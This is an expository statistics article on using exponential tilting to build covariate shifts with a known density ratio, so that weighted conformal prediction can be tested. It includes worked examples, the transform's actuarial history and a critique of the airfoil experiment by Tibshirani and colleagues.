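# Exponential tilting: testing uncertainty methods on covariate shifts with a known density ratio

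## Covariate shift, density ratios and prediction sets

Exponential tilting reweights a dataset by the factor exp(β·x) so that its inputs follow a new distribution with a known relation to the old one. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use it to test whether methods that attach a margin of uncertainty to predictions stay reliable after the inputs change. They create the shift artificially because these methods require the density ratio between the new and old input distributions, which ordinary data do not supply.

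### When the inputs change

A model's training and calibration data come from a source distribution, P, and the data it is used on come from a target distribution, Q. The change from P to Q is a covariate shift if the distribution of the inputs X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y given X stays the same. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from MRI scans. Researchers calibrate it on half infants and half adults, and clinics then use it on a population of 5% infants and 95% adults. This is a covariate shift if a given scan still indicates the same diseases with the same probabilities. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) credits the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

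The density ratio w(x) measures how many times as likely an input x is under the target as under the source. It equals q(x)/p(x), where p is the source input density and q is the target input density. Many papers call it the likelihood ratio or the importance. If the scans within each age group have the same distribution in both places, the ratio in the MRI example is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 for every infant scan and 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 for every adult scan.

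These numbers are useful because they turn source averages into target averages. For any function h of the input and the outcome whose average exists,

E_Q[h(X,Y)] = E_P[w(X) h(X,Y)].

On the left is an average over the target, where nobody has outcomes yet. On the right is an average over the source, where outcomes are plentiful. The derivation is short:

E_Q[h(X,Y)] = ∫∫ h(x,y) q(y|x) q(x) dy dx

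= ∫∫ h(x,y) p(y|x) q(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ h(x,y) p(y|x) w(x) p(x) dy dx

= E_P[w(X) h(X,Y)].

The second line replaces q(y|x) with p(y|x). This is the only step that uses the stability of Y given X, and it is false without that stability. The third line writes q(x) as w(x)p(x), which requires the source to contain every kind of input that the target contains. For example, if the source contains only infants' scans, no weighting can make it match a target of adults' scans.

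The identity is old and general. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021), which studies how people's features shift in response to a model, calls it "a classic trick". Sugiyama and colleagues used it to prove that a weighted form of cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of target error, with no conditions on the loss function or the type of model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model errs on 30% of infants and 10% of adults. Its error rate is 20% on the balanced source and 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11% on the target. The weighted source average gives the same figure: 0.5 × 0.1 × 30% + 0.5 × 1.9 × 10% = 11%. Now suppose the new clinics apply a stricter diagnostic criterion, so that the same adult scans receive different labels and the model errs on 25% of adults. The true target error is now about 25%, but the weighted average is still 11% because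 neither the source data nor w reflects the new criterion. This change in the distribution of Y given X is called a conditional shift.

### Coverage and split conformal prediction

A prediction set is an interval or a list of labels that should contain the true outcome. It describes the uncertainty of a single prediction, whereas an error rate describes the model as a whole. Coverage is the share of test points whose prediction set contains the true outcome. The user picks a tolerated miss rate α and asks for coverage of at least 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means coverage of at least 90%.

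Conformal prediction is a family of methods that reach this target without assumptions about the model or the form of the data distribution. The commonest member is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out for numerical outcomes roughly as follows:

1. Fit a model f on one part of the data.
2. On the remaining n points, the calibration data, compute the size of each error, |Y − f(X)|.
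3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from f(x) minus the threshold to f(x) plus the threshold.

Any other score that grows as the outcome fits the model less well can replace the absolute error. A bad model produces large errors and therefore wide intervals, but the coverage still holds.

This works because, if the test point comes from the same distribution as the n calibration points, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks when all the errors are sorted together (ignoring ties). The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Using n + 1 instead of n matters in small samples. With ten calibration points and a 90% target, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest error. Pournaderi (2026) points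 out in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that this covers only 9/11 of the time, or 82%. The corrected rule takes the tenth smallest error, which covers 10/11 of the time.

The coverage guarantee is an average over test points and possible calibration samples. An unlucky calibration sample can give a threshold whose prediction sets miss the true label too often for as long as the threshold is used. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses this limit. The guarantee also doesn't ensure 90% coverage for a subgroup, such as infants, when coverage is 90% overall.

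The ranking argument fails under covariate shift because the test error no longer behaves like one more calibration error. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two groups, one with small errors and one with large errors. If the small-error group is more common in the source than in the target, the calibration errors are too small, so the threshold is too low and coverage falls below the intended level. In the MRI example, with the error pattern invented above, the opposite would happen, because too many hard-to-predict infants in the calibration data would make the sets needlessly large for a mostly adult population.

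### Weighted conformal prediction

The identity suggests the repair. Let h(X,Y) equal 1 when the error is at most t and 0 otherwise. The identity then expresses the distribution of errors under the target through errors in the source, each counted w(X) times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built a conformal method on this. Each calibration point i receives the normalised weight

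p_i(x) = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)),

where x is the test input. The test point itself receives the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the errors under these weights.

The test point has a weight but no known error, because its outcome is unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues place its weight at infinity, as if its error exceeded all the others. This does not change which outcomes the set contains. Raising a value that is already above a quantile does not change the quantile, so the test error exceeds the threshold computed with infinity exactly when it exceeds the threshold computed with its real value.

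The proof of coverage weights the possible ranks of the test error instead of treating them as equally likely. It pools the n calibration points and the test point without recording which is which. If point i was the test point, the joint density of the pool is the product of all n + 1 source densities times w(x_i). The extra factor depends only on x_i because p(y|x) cancels, which again requires it to be the same in source and target. Since the product of source densities is the same for every i, the probability that point i was the test point is w(x_i) divided by the sum of all the weights. The test error therefore behaves like one draw from the weighted list of errors, and such a draw falls at or below the list's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

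This guarantees the same kind of lower bound on coverage as before, at any sample size and for any model, provided that w is the true density ratio, that it is finite, and that the distribution of Y given X has not changed. Without weights or ties, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With weights, Tibshirani and colleagues see no useful upper bound unless the weight function is restricted, because a single heavily weighted point can cause a large jump in the weighted distribution.

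The method needs w only up to a constant factor. Multiplying every weight by ten, including the test point's, leaves each p_i(x) unchanged because the ten cancels between the numerator and denominator. So a user who knows that w is 19 times as large for adults' scans as for infants' scans can use the weights 19 and 1 without calculating the exact values, 1.9 and 0.1. Exponential tilting relies on this property because its factor exp(β·x) is a density ratio without its normalizing constant.

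### A worked example

Suppose nine calibration points have errors 1, 2, ..., 9, and the target coverage is 80%. Unweighted split conformal prediction uses the kth smallest error as the threshold, with k = 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, so the threshold is 8.

Now let the inputs behind errors 1 to 6 have weight 1 and those behind errors 7 to 9 have weight 4, so the target contains more of the inputs on which the model does badly. The calibration weights sum to 6 + 12 = 18. The table gives the share of the total weight at or below each candidate threshold, for a test point of weight 1 (total 19) and one of weight 8 (total 26).

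| Candidate threshold | Calibration weight at or below it | Share if the test weight is 1 | Share if the test weight is 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 32% | 23% |
| 7 | 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 8 | 14 | 74% | 54% |
| 9 | 18 | 95% | 69% |
| infinity | 18 | 100% with the test point | 100% with the test point |

For the test point of weight 1, a threshold of 8 reaches only 74%, so the threshold rises to 9. Only the relative importance of the nine errors has changed, not the errors themselves or the model.

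For the test point of weight 8, the calibration errors together carry only 69% of the total weight. The other 31% is the test point's own weight, which is placed at infinity. No finite threshold covers 80% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set is the whole number line. With these calibration weights, this happens for every test weight above 4.5, where the test point's share passes 20%.

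A prediction set can be infinite because a large w(x) marks an input that is common in the target and rare in the source, so the calibration data contain too little evidence about errors on similar inputs. Ordinary split conformal prediction also gives infinite sets when data are scarce. For example, with three calibration points and a desired coverage of 80%, k is 4, but there are only three errors. An infinite set always contains the true value, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but it gives the user no information.

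Infinite prediction sets can be common. In a simulation with a strong shift and 500 calibration points, Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, found that 38% of test points received the whole line at a 90% target. Infinite sets always contain the outcome, so they raise overall coverage. If overall coverage were exactly 90% in this case, the finite sets would cover only about 84% of their outcomes.

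### The missing ratio

Everything so far has assumed that w is known, but nobody knows w in real data. Sugiyama and colleagues state that their theory assumes a known ratio and that their experiments use estimates instead. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the weighted conformal guarantee as one for "a known covariate shift".

The density ratio w(x) can sometimes be estimated from source and target inputs alone. Tibshirani and colleagues describe one approach, which is to train a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If the classifier gives an input x the probability c(x) of coming from the target, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) estimate w(x) up to a constant, which is all weighted conformal prediction needs. This can work well with a few input variables, but the ratio is hard to learn when there are many. Partly for this reason, Pournaderi considers weighted conformal prediction among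 the most fragile tools of its field in practice.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1 − α − E_P|w(X) − ŵ(X)| on coverage when the estimated ratio ŵ is used in place of w. In the MRI clinic example, if an analyst believes that 20% of the clinics' patients are infants when the true share is 5%, the estimated ratios are 0.4 and 1.6 instead of 0.1 and 1.9. The average gap is 0.3, so a 90% guarantee falls to 60%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but the analyst cannot compute the bound because it depends on the true w.

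Suppose prediction sets built for 90% coverage contain only 78% of outcomes at a hospital. Several problems could cause this shortfall, and the coverage figure alone doesn't show which one did. The estimate of w may have been poor, or doctors there may label the same scans differently, which weighting by inputs can't correct. The threshold may have come out too low by chance because a few heavily weighted calibration points determined it, or the code may contain an error.

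Measuring a shift is not enough to tell how much coverage will be lost. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines prediction tasks with data split in time around the COVID-19 pandemic. The inputs shifted substantially in every task, yet one task lost only 0.1 percentage points of coverage while another lost 71.6, even though the model's accuracy on that second task rose. The study also measured how far the distribution of outcomes had moved, but this only partly separated the severe losses from the mild ones. It is a limited guide because a pure covariate shift can change the distribution of outcomes too. For example, a clinic that sees fewer infants will see fewer diseases of infancy, even if the probability of disease given a scan is unchanged.

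*WATCH* (2025) tries to distinguish covariate shift from a change in Y given X by running two monitors, one on the inputs alone and one on the errors after weighting. An alarm from only the error monitor suggests a change in Y given X. If both monitors raise an alarm, *WATCH* diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. That diagnosis seems premature, because a simultaneous change in the inputs and in Y given X would also trigger both alarms.

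An analyst who knew the true w could at least rule out the estimate as a possible cause. The true w is unknown for data from a real change of place or time, so researchers create their own shifts.

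## How exponential tilting produces a known density ratio

To create a shift with a known density ratio, researchers choose the ratio first and build the target distribution from it. They start with a positive function v(x) that has a finite average under the source density p(x). They multiply p(x) by v(x) and divide by that average so that the result, the target density q(x), integrates to one. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then v(x) divided by a constant, for any p. Exponential tilting uses v(x) = exp(β·x), where β·x = β_1x_1 + … + β_dx_d is a weighted sum of the input variables. The tilt vector β sets the direction and strength of the shift.

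### The tilt and its density ratio

With P and Q standing for the distributions of the inputs, the definition is

dQ(x) = exp(β·x) dP(x) / M(β), where M(β) = E_P[exp(β·X)].

M is the moment generating function of the source inputs, and its only job here is to make the probabilities sum to one. Dividing both sides by dP(x) gives the density ratio:

w(x) = exp(β·x) / M(β).

The source density cancels out of the ratio, so the construction works on real data. We can't write down the joint density of fifty clinical measurements, but we can easily compute β·x for a patient. M(β) still depends on the source, but it is a single number, and weighted conformal prediction works without it. The log of the ratio is linear in the inputs, so raising x_j by one unit multiplies w by exp(β_j).

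A tilt never adds a kind of input that the source lacks, so the source always covers the target, as weighting requires. A tilt also never removes a kind of input entirely, because exp(β·x) is always positive.

For example, let X take the values 0, 1 and 2 with source probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let β = ln 2, so that exp(βx) = 2^x.

| x | Source probability | Raw weight | Product | Target probability | w(x) |
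| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 2.11 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.9 | 1 | |

The products sum to M(β) = 1.9, and dividing them by 1.9 gives the target probabilities. The mean of X rises from 0.7 to about 1.16.

One way to carry out this tilt is to keep each source point independently with a probability proportional to its raw weight: 1/4 for x = 0, 1/2 for x = 1 and 1 for x = 2. Of 1,000 source points, this keeps on average 125, 150 and 200 respectively, or 26%, 32% and 42% of the 475 points kept. In practice, researchers usually draw the tilted test set from a finite pool of held-out points, which raises a separate question about exactness.

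### Why the outcomes keep their relation to the inputs

Suppose the points in the example are patients, and the probability of disease is 10% at x = 0, 20% at x = 1 and 50% at x = 2. The 1,000 source patients include 50 + 60 + 100 = 210 with the disease, or 21%. The 475 kept patients include on average 12.5 + 30 + 100 = 142.5 with the disease, or 30%. The disease is more common overall, but the probability of disease at each value of x is unchanged because the selection depended only on x.

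The general argument is just as short. If a point (x, y) survives with probability a(x), the joint density of the survivors is proportional to p(x) p(y|x) a(x). To get the distribution of Y at a fixed x, divide by the same expression summed over all outcomes:

q(y|x) = p(x) p(y|x) a(x) / [p(x) a(x) ∫ p(y'|x) dy'] = p(y|x).

The factor a(x) cancels because it doesn't depend on y. The tilt is therefore a pure covariate shift, as long as the retained outcomes are the original ones.

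Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, separates this case from selection that depends on the outcome, and adds that the model's inputs must include every variable that affects the selection. Suppose a researcher tilts a sample of patients towards old age but gives the model only their scans. If older patients are more often ill than younger ones with the same scan, the tilt raises the probability of disease given the scan, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift in the model's inputs. The ratio is still exact as a function of age, so weighted conformal prediction remains valid if its weights use age. Estimating the ratio from scans alone would not be enough.

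*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) instead builds the exponent from features of both the input x and the outcome y. Using only input features gives covariate shift, while using only outcome features gives label shift, in which the outcome frequencies change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not.

### Tilting a Gaussian

If the source is normal with mean μ and variance σ², completing the square shows what the tilt does:

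exp(βx) exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) = exp(βμ + σ²β²/2) exp(−(x − μ − σ²β)²/(2σ²)).

The first factor on the right is M(β), which doesn't depend on x and cancels when we normalise. This leaves a normal density with the same variance and the mean shifted to μ + σ²β. For several inputs with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the same algebra turns N(μ, Σ) into N(μ + Σβ, Σ).

Because the new mean depends on Σ, tilting one input also shifts the mean of any input correlated with it. If two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, tilting with β = (1, 0) moves the mean by Σβ = (1, 0.8). The second input shifts almost as far as the first even though its coefficient is zero. Tibshirani and colleagues used β = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, and describe only the first and fifth inputs as tilted. Only those two appear in the exponent, but the distributions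 of the other three also change if they depend on the tilted inputs, so understanding how the test data differ from the source requires looking at all five.

Any two Gaussians with the same invertible covariance are tilts of each other, with β = Σ⁻¹(μ_Q − μ_P). If their covariances differ, the log ratio contains quadratic terms, which a linear exponent can't reproduce. Only a Gaussian keeps the same spread under every tilt. Tilting an exponential distribution, for example, changes its rate from λ to λ − β, so a positive β increases both its mean and its spread.

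### When the tilt exists

The definition requires M(β) to be finite, and for some distributions it isn't. For an exponential distribution with rate λ, the tilted density is proportional to exp(−(λ − β)x), which has a finite integral only if β is below λ. *Notes on risk theory* (2011) gives the corresponding calculation for a Gamma distribution with shape a and scale 1, whose moment generating function is (1 − β)^(−a) and diverges as β approaches 1. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938), Cramér explicitly assumed that M(β) is finite in some interval around zero (his Condition A).

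Heavy-tailed distributions fail this condition. If a density falls off like 1/x³, multiplying it by exp(βx) for any positive β gives a function that eventually grows without limit. A negative β works if the variable can't be negative, because exp(βx) is then at most 1. If both tails are heavy, as in Student's t distribution, the only possible tilt is β = 0.

This problem is easy to miss in an experiment because a finite dataset always has a finite sum of weights, so the code runs without an error. Suppose an input exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t above 1, and the tilt uses β = 0.5. The largest of 100 points is typically around 10 and has a raw weight of about 150. The largest of 10,000 points is typically around 100 and has a raw weight of about 5 × 10²¹, which is usually much larger than all the other weights combined. The tilted test set then consists mostly of copies of one point.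 Collecting more data makes this worse, because the sample tilt doesn't converge to any population tilt.

Taking the logarithm of the input solves this. In the example, log X has an exponential distribution with rate 2, so a tilt on log X exists for every β below 2.

### Combining and reversing tilts

Tilting by β_1 and then by β_2 is the same as tilting once by β_1 + β_2, because the exponentials multiply. Tilting by −β therefore undoes a tilt by β. In the three-point example, weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 turn the target probabilities 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

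Researchers need the inverse of the tilting factor as the weight when they tilt the calibration data instead of the test data. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) tilts calibration data from Tennessee's student-teacher achievement study. It draws 100 calibration points with probabilities proportional to exp(ζ·x), where each of the 19 coefficients of ζ is a random multiple of −0.5 between −3 and 0. The tilted data are the source and the untilted data are the target, so the correct weight is exp(−ζ·x).

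A mistake in the sign doubles the shift instead of removing it. Weighting the tilted three-point data by 1, 2 and 4 again changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65, which are even further from the original. The resulting coverage error would look like a failure of weighted conformal prediction, even though the wrong ratio caused it.

### Units

The effect of a given β depends on the units of x. If a researcher converts a length from metres to centimetres, every value is multiplied by 100, so β must be divided by 100 to give the same tilt. Adding a constant c to x has no effect, because exp(β(x + c)) = exp(βc) exp(βx) and the factor exp(βc) cancels in the normaliser. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin therefore leaves the tilt unchanged, but converting them to Fahrenheit changes it, because that conversion also multiplies them by 1.8.

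In the wing data of Tibshirani and colleagues, both inputs with non-zero coefficients are logarithms: the log of the sound's frequency and the log of a thickness measured on the wing's surface. If these are natural logarithms, then

exp(−log frequency + log thickness) = thickness / frequency,

and a recording at 800 Hz gets 1.25 times the weight of an otherwise identical one at 1,000 Hz. With the same coefficient of −1 on the raw frequency in hertz, the first recording would get exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, times the weight of the second. The tilted data would consist almost entirely of the lowest-frequency recordings.

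If inputs aren't scaled, two papers can use the same β and still test shifts of very different sizes. A common remedy is to divide each input by its source standard deviation before tilting. A coefficient of 0.5 then moves the mean of a Gaussian input by half a standard deviation, provided the input is uncorrelated with the others. Even then, β doesn't fully measure the strength of the shift, which also depends on the correlations between inputs and how long their tails are.

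### The least change that moves the mean

Many weight functions would raise the mean of X by the same amount, so why use this one? One answer is that, among all distributions with a given mean, the tilt is closest to the source in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions G and P with densities g and p, this divergence is

KL(G‖P) = E_G[log(g(X)/p(X))].

It is zero if G and P are the same and positive otherwise. To prove the claim, let Q be the tilt with mean m, and let G be any other distribution with mean m and a finite divergence from P. Inserting q into the ratio splits the divergence into two parts:

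KL(G‖P) = E_G[log(g(X)/q(X))] + E_G[log(q(X)/p(X))]

= KL(G‖Q) + E_G[β·X − log M(β)]

= KL(G‖Q) + β·m − log M(β).

The last two terms are the same for every G with mean m. Only KL(G‖Q) varies, and it reaches its minimum of zero when G = Q.

In the three-point example, the tilt has a divergence of 1.158 × ln 2 − ln 1.9, or about 0.16. A distribution with probability 0.42 at x = 0, none at x = 1 and 0.58 at x = 2 has the same mean, but its divergence is about 0.54 because it changes the source more than is needed to reach that mean.

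Actuaries had used the tilt for decades, but Kremer (1982) thought that at first sight the tilt "looks a little bit artificial", so he published this result for them in *A Characterization of the Esscher-Transformation*. His version covers a single variable with a bounded range, and he credits the underlying theorem to a 1959 book by Kullback.

The property also suggests how to choose β. Instead of picking coefficients and seeing what happens, a researcher can pick the desired mean and solve for β. The equation to solve is ∇log M(β) = m, since differentiating log M(β) gives E_P[X exp(β·X)]/M(β), which is the mean under the tilt. To bring the mean of the three-point example to exactly 1, write r for exp(β). The condition is

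0.3r + 0.4r² = 0.5 + 0.3r + 0.2r²,

so r² = 2.5 and β is about 0.46. No tilt can bring the mean to 2 or beyond, because the source has no values above 2 and the tilt always leaves some probability on 0 and 1.

This makes tilting a sensible default for someone who wants to change an average and has no other view about how the target should differ, but it is weak evidence about real shifts. Patients differ between hospitals because of referral patterns, local geography, equipment and much else, and I see no reason to expect their combined effect to be the smallest change consistent with a new mean.

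### From insurance to machine learning

F. Esscher published the transformation in an actuarial journal in 1932. He wanted to estimate the probability that an insurer's total claims exceed some large amount. As Kremer explains, the standard approximation (the Edgeworth expansion, a refinement of the normal curve) works well near the mean but badly in the tail. Esscher therefore tilted the distribution until its mean equalled the large amount, and applied the approximation to the tilted distribution. The known density ratio between the two distributions converts the result back to a probability under the original distribution.

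Cramér, who also worked on insurance, used the same technique in 1938 to prove what mathematicians regard as the first large deviation theorem. The theorem describes how quickly the probability of an extreme sum shrinks as the number of terms grows. Actuaries still call the tilt the Esscher transform, and it is also commonly called "exponential twisting".

Exponential tilting has a second use in simulation. Suppose we want the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 1 in 32,000. Most runs of 10,000 ordinary draws contain no such value. Tilting with β = 4 gives a normal distribution with mean 4, so half of the draws exceed 4, and weighting each of these by exp(8 − 4x) recovers the original probability on average. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, applied this idea to random walks that stop on leaving an interval.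 For a walk that tends to drift down, he estimated the chance of leaving at the top by simulating a tilted walk that drifts up, and he identified the tilt that is optimal as the upper boundary moves farther away. *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* credits him with the first efficient algorithm of this kind for light-tailed steps. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, later unified and extended such optimality results.

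In machine learning, artificial shifts with known ratios came from work on sample selection bias, where some members of a population are more likely than others to enter the training data. Zadrozny took the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, but left the test set unchanged. The ratio of test to training density was therefore known up to a constant factor, with a value of 1 for people under 30 and 9 for everyone else. As the biased training set grew, the error rate rose for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats inputs as independent within each class. For logistic regression, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank.

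Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006) compared estimated weights with the true ones in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Their data described 699 breast tumours using nine features on an integer scale. In one experiment, they kept training cases with probability 0.8 if a chosen feature exceeded 5 and 0.2 otherwise. In another, they selected cases with probability proportional to exp(−‖x − x̄‖²/20), where x̄ is the training mean. Expanding the square shows that this is also an exponential tilt, with the squared length of x as an extra feature in the exponent.

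Their method, kernel mean matching, weights the training data so that the averages of many features match those of the test data. In both experiments, models trained with these weights predicted about as well as models trained with the true ratio, or better. So the true ratio doesn't always give the most accurate model, at least in small samples, but it remains the benchmark for a coverage guarantee that assumes it. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) then analysed how errors in estimated weights affect a trained model's accuracy.

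When Tibshirani and colleagues tilted the wing data in 2019, the formula was 87 years old and the practice of biasing a dataset on purpose was well established. They added a test of prediction intervals in which the true ratio, or oracle weights, could be compared with estimates. Their tilt also suits logistic regression, one of the estimators they tried, because its log odds are linear in x.

### Why image corruptions have no usable ratio

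Artificial shifts don't always have a known density ratio. The widely used benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, to photographs at five levels of severity. A tilt changes how often existing inputs appear, whereas a corruption replaces each input with a new one. To compute w for a foggy photograph, we would need its density among foggy photographs and among clean ones, and nobody can compute either. If such an image never occurs among clean photographs, no finite ratio exists.

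In one dimension, adding 1 to every draw from a standard normal distribution gives a normal distribution with mean 1, and so does tilting with β = 1. But we know the density ratio for the addition only because we know the source density. Tilting also keeps each outcome with its own input, while the addition attaches the outcome observed at x to the input x + 1, which generally changes the distribution of Y given X. Image benchmarks largely avoid this last problem, because fog in a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label.

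In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) tested learned density ratios both with and without a known true ratio, using a 90% coverage target. On a synthetic regression task with known ratios, the learned ratios worked well but tended to undercover slightly. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, average coverage was 30% without correction and only 48% with learned ratios. They interpret this shortfall as a sign that accurate ratios are hard to learn. That is plausible, but ImageNet-C has no known true ratio to check it against.

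## The case for tests with a known density ratio

The main argument for tilted data is that a researcher can replace estimated weights with the true ones and measure coverage again. On ImageNet-C, this comparison would show how much of the coverage shortfall in Correia and Louizos's experiment came from poor weights.

A tilt is meant to satisfy the assumptions of the coverage theorem for weighted conformal prediction, so average coverage with the true weights should be at least 90%. If it is clearly lower, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or in how the researcher drew the data.

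Researchers can also repeat a tilt, which makes it easier to rule out an unlucky calibration sample. A hospital that moves to a new scanner provides only one instance of that change, but with a tilt, researchers can redraw the calibration data and the tilted test set thousands of times and compare the average result with the theorem.

A known ratio also helps researchers separate three sources of error. Running an unweighted method on untilted and then on tilted test points shows the effect of ignoring the shift. Giving the method the true weights should remove that effect but leave the variance that weighting adds, because fewer calibration points now effectively determine the threshold. Replacing the true weights with estimated ones, and changing nothing else, shows the effect of estimation error. On a natural shift, researchers can run the method without weights or with estimated weights,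 but not with the true ones, so they see the added variance and the estimation error mixed together, along with the effect of any conditional shift.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues made all of these comparisons in 2019 on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, or wing sections. The outcome is the sound pressure level. The five inputs are the log of the sound's frequency, the angle of attack, the chord length (the distance from the front edge to the back), the air speed, and the log of a thickness measured on the wing's surface. Each trial went as follows:

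1. Split the data at random into 25% for fitting a linear regression, 25% for calibration and 50% for testing, or about 376, 376 and 751 points.
2. Draw a shifted test set from the 751 test points, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to exp(β·x), where β = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1). This set is a quarter of the size of its pool, or about 188 points.
3. Build 90% prediction intervals with and without weights, and record the share of test outcomes that they contain.

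These are the average coverages over 5,000 trials:

| Test points | Weights | Average coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unshifted | None | 90.2% |
| Tilted | None | 82.2% |
| Tilted | True ratio | 90.8% |
| Tilted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Tilted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The unshifted result is good evidence that the splitting, calibration and scoring all worked before any weights were applied. With 376 calibration points, the threshold is the 340th smallest error, since 0.9 × 377 = 339.3, which rounds up to 340. Ignoring ties, the ranking argument gives an expected coverage of 340/377, or 90.2%, which matches the experiment.

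The tilt raises the unweighted method's miss rate from 9.8% to 17.8%. Tibshirani and colleagues had reason to expect some effect, because the scatter in the noise level varies with the inputs.

With the true weights, average coverage returns to 90.8%, consistent with the theorem's guarantee of at least 90%.

The averages are precise for this dataset. Even if coverage had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across trials, the mean of 5,000 trials would have a standard error of 0.07 points. But the trials all reshuffle the same 1,503 measurements, so this precision doesn't carry over to other data.

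### The variance that weighting adds

A user has only one calibration sample, so the spread of coverage across trials matters as well as the average. With the true weights, coverage varied more from trial to trial than for the unweighted method on unshifted data. Tibshirani and colleagues attributed the extra variation to a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted points that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample.

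Tibshirani and colleagues tested whether the smaller effective sample size explains the extra spread in the weighted method's coverage. In every trial, they computed the effective sample size from the true weights and drew that many points at random from the calibration data. To isolate the effect of sample size, they then ran ordinary unweighted split conformal prediction with these points on the unshifted test set. The resulting coverages had almost the same distribution as those of the weighted method, and they concluded that the smaller effective sample size fully explains the extra spread.

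"Fully" seems slightly too strong. The evidence is a visual match between two histograms, and the two methods were evaluated on test sets of different sizes. If the true coverage is 90%, sampling noise alone moves the observed coverage by about 2.2 percentage points with 188 test points and about 1.1 with 751. A stricter control would have used the same number of test points for both methods. Still, the match suggests that the size of the calibration set accounts for most of the difference. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, repeated the control for 80% intervals and again found similar spreads on both the airfoil data and simulated data.

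The spread in coverage after weighting appeared in this experiment even with the exact ratio, so a better estimate of w could not have removed it. An analyst who saw such erratic coverage might try to improve that estimate, when more calibration data would have helped.

### What happened to the intervals

Intervals can reach their target coverage and still be too wide to be useful, so Tibshirani and colleagues also recorded the median interval length in each trial. The unweighted method's lengths were the same with and without the shift, because the tilt changed only the test points and the unweighted threshold doesn't depend on them. An analyst who monitored only interval length would have missed the fall in coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%.

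The intervals with true weights were longer than the unweighted ones from the control with equal effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues say this is expected because they fitted the regression to the source distribution and, for simplicity, didn't adjust it for the target, as they ideally should have. But the varying scatter they point out in the data could also lengthen the intervals. If the tilt favours recordings whose noise level is inherently harder to predict, even a regression fitted perfectly to the target would need wider intervals there. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, but the known ratio would make it easy to try, since the same weights could be used to refit the regression.

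### Error in the estimated ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights with two classifiers: logistic regression, which suits this tilt, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and has to learn the form of the ratio from the data. Average coverage was 91.0% with both, and coverage varied only slightly more than it did with the true weights. Estimation error appears to have had almost no effect on average coverage.

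Intervals with random-forest weights varied more in length than those with logistic-regression weights and were sometimes much longer. In about 2% of cases, the forest gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

That limit prevents infinite weights but not infinite intervals. With 376 calibration points and 188 shifted ones, accurate classifier odds would average about 188/376 = 0.5 over the calibration points, so the calibration weights would sum to about 188. A test point with a weight above 21 would then make up more than 10% of the total weight, which makes a 90% interval infinite. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. The median length in a trial stays finite unless at least half of the intervals are infinite, so a trial with a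 finite median could still have many infinite intervals. Infinite intervals may also account for part of the forest's 91.0% coverage.

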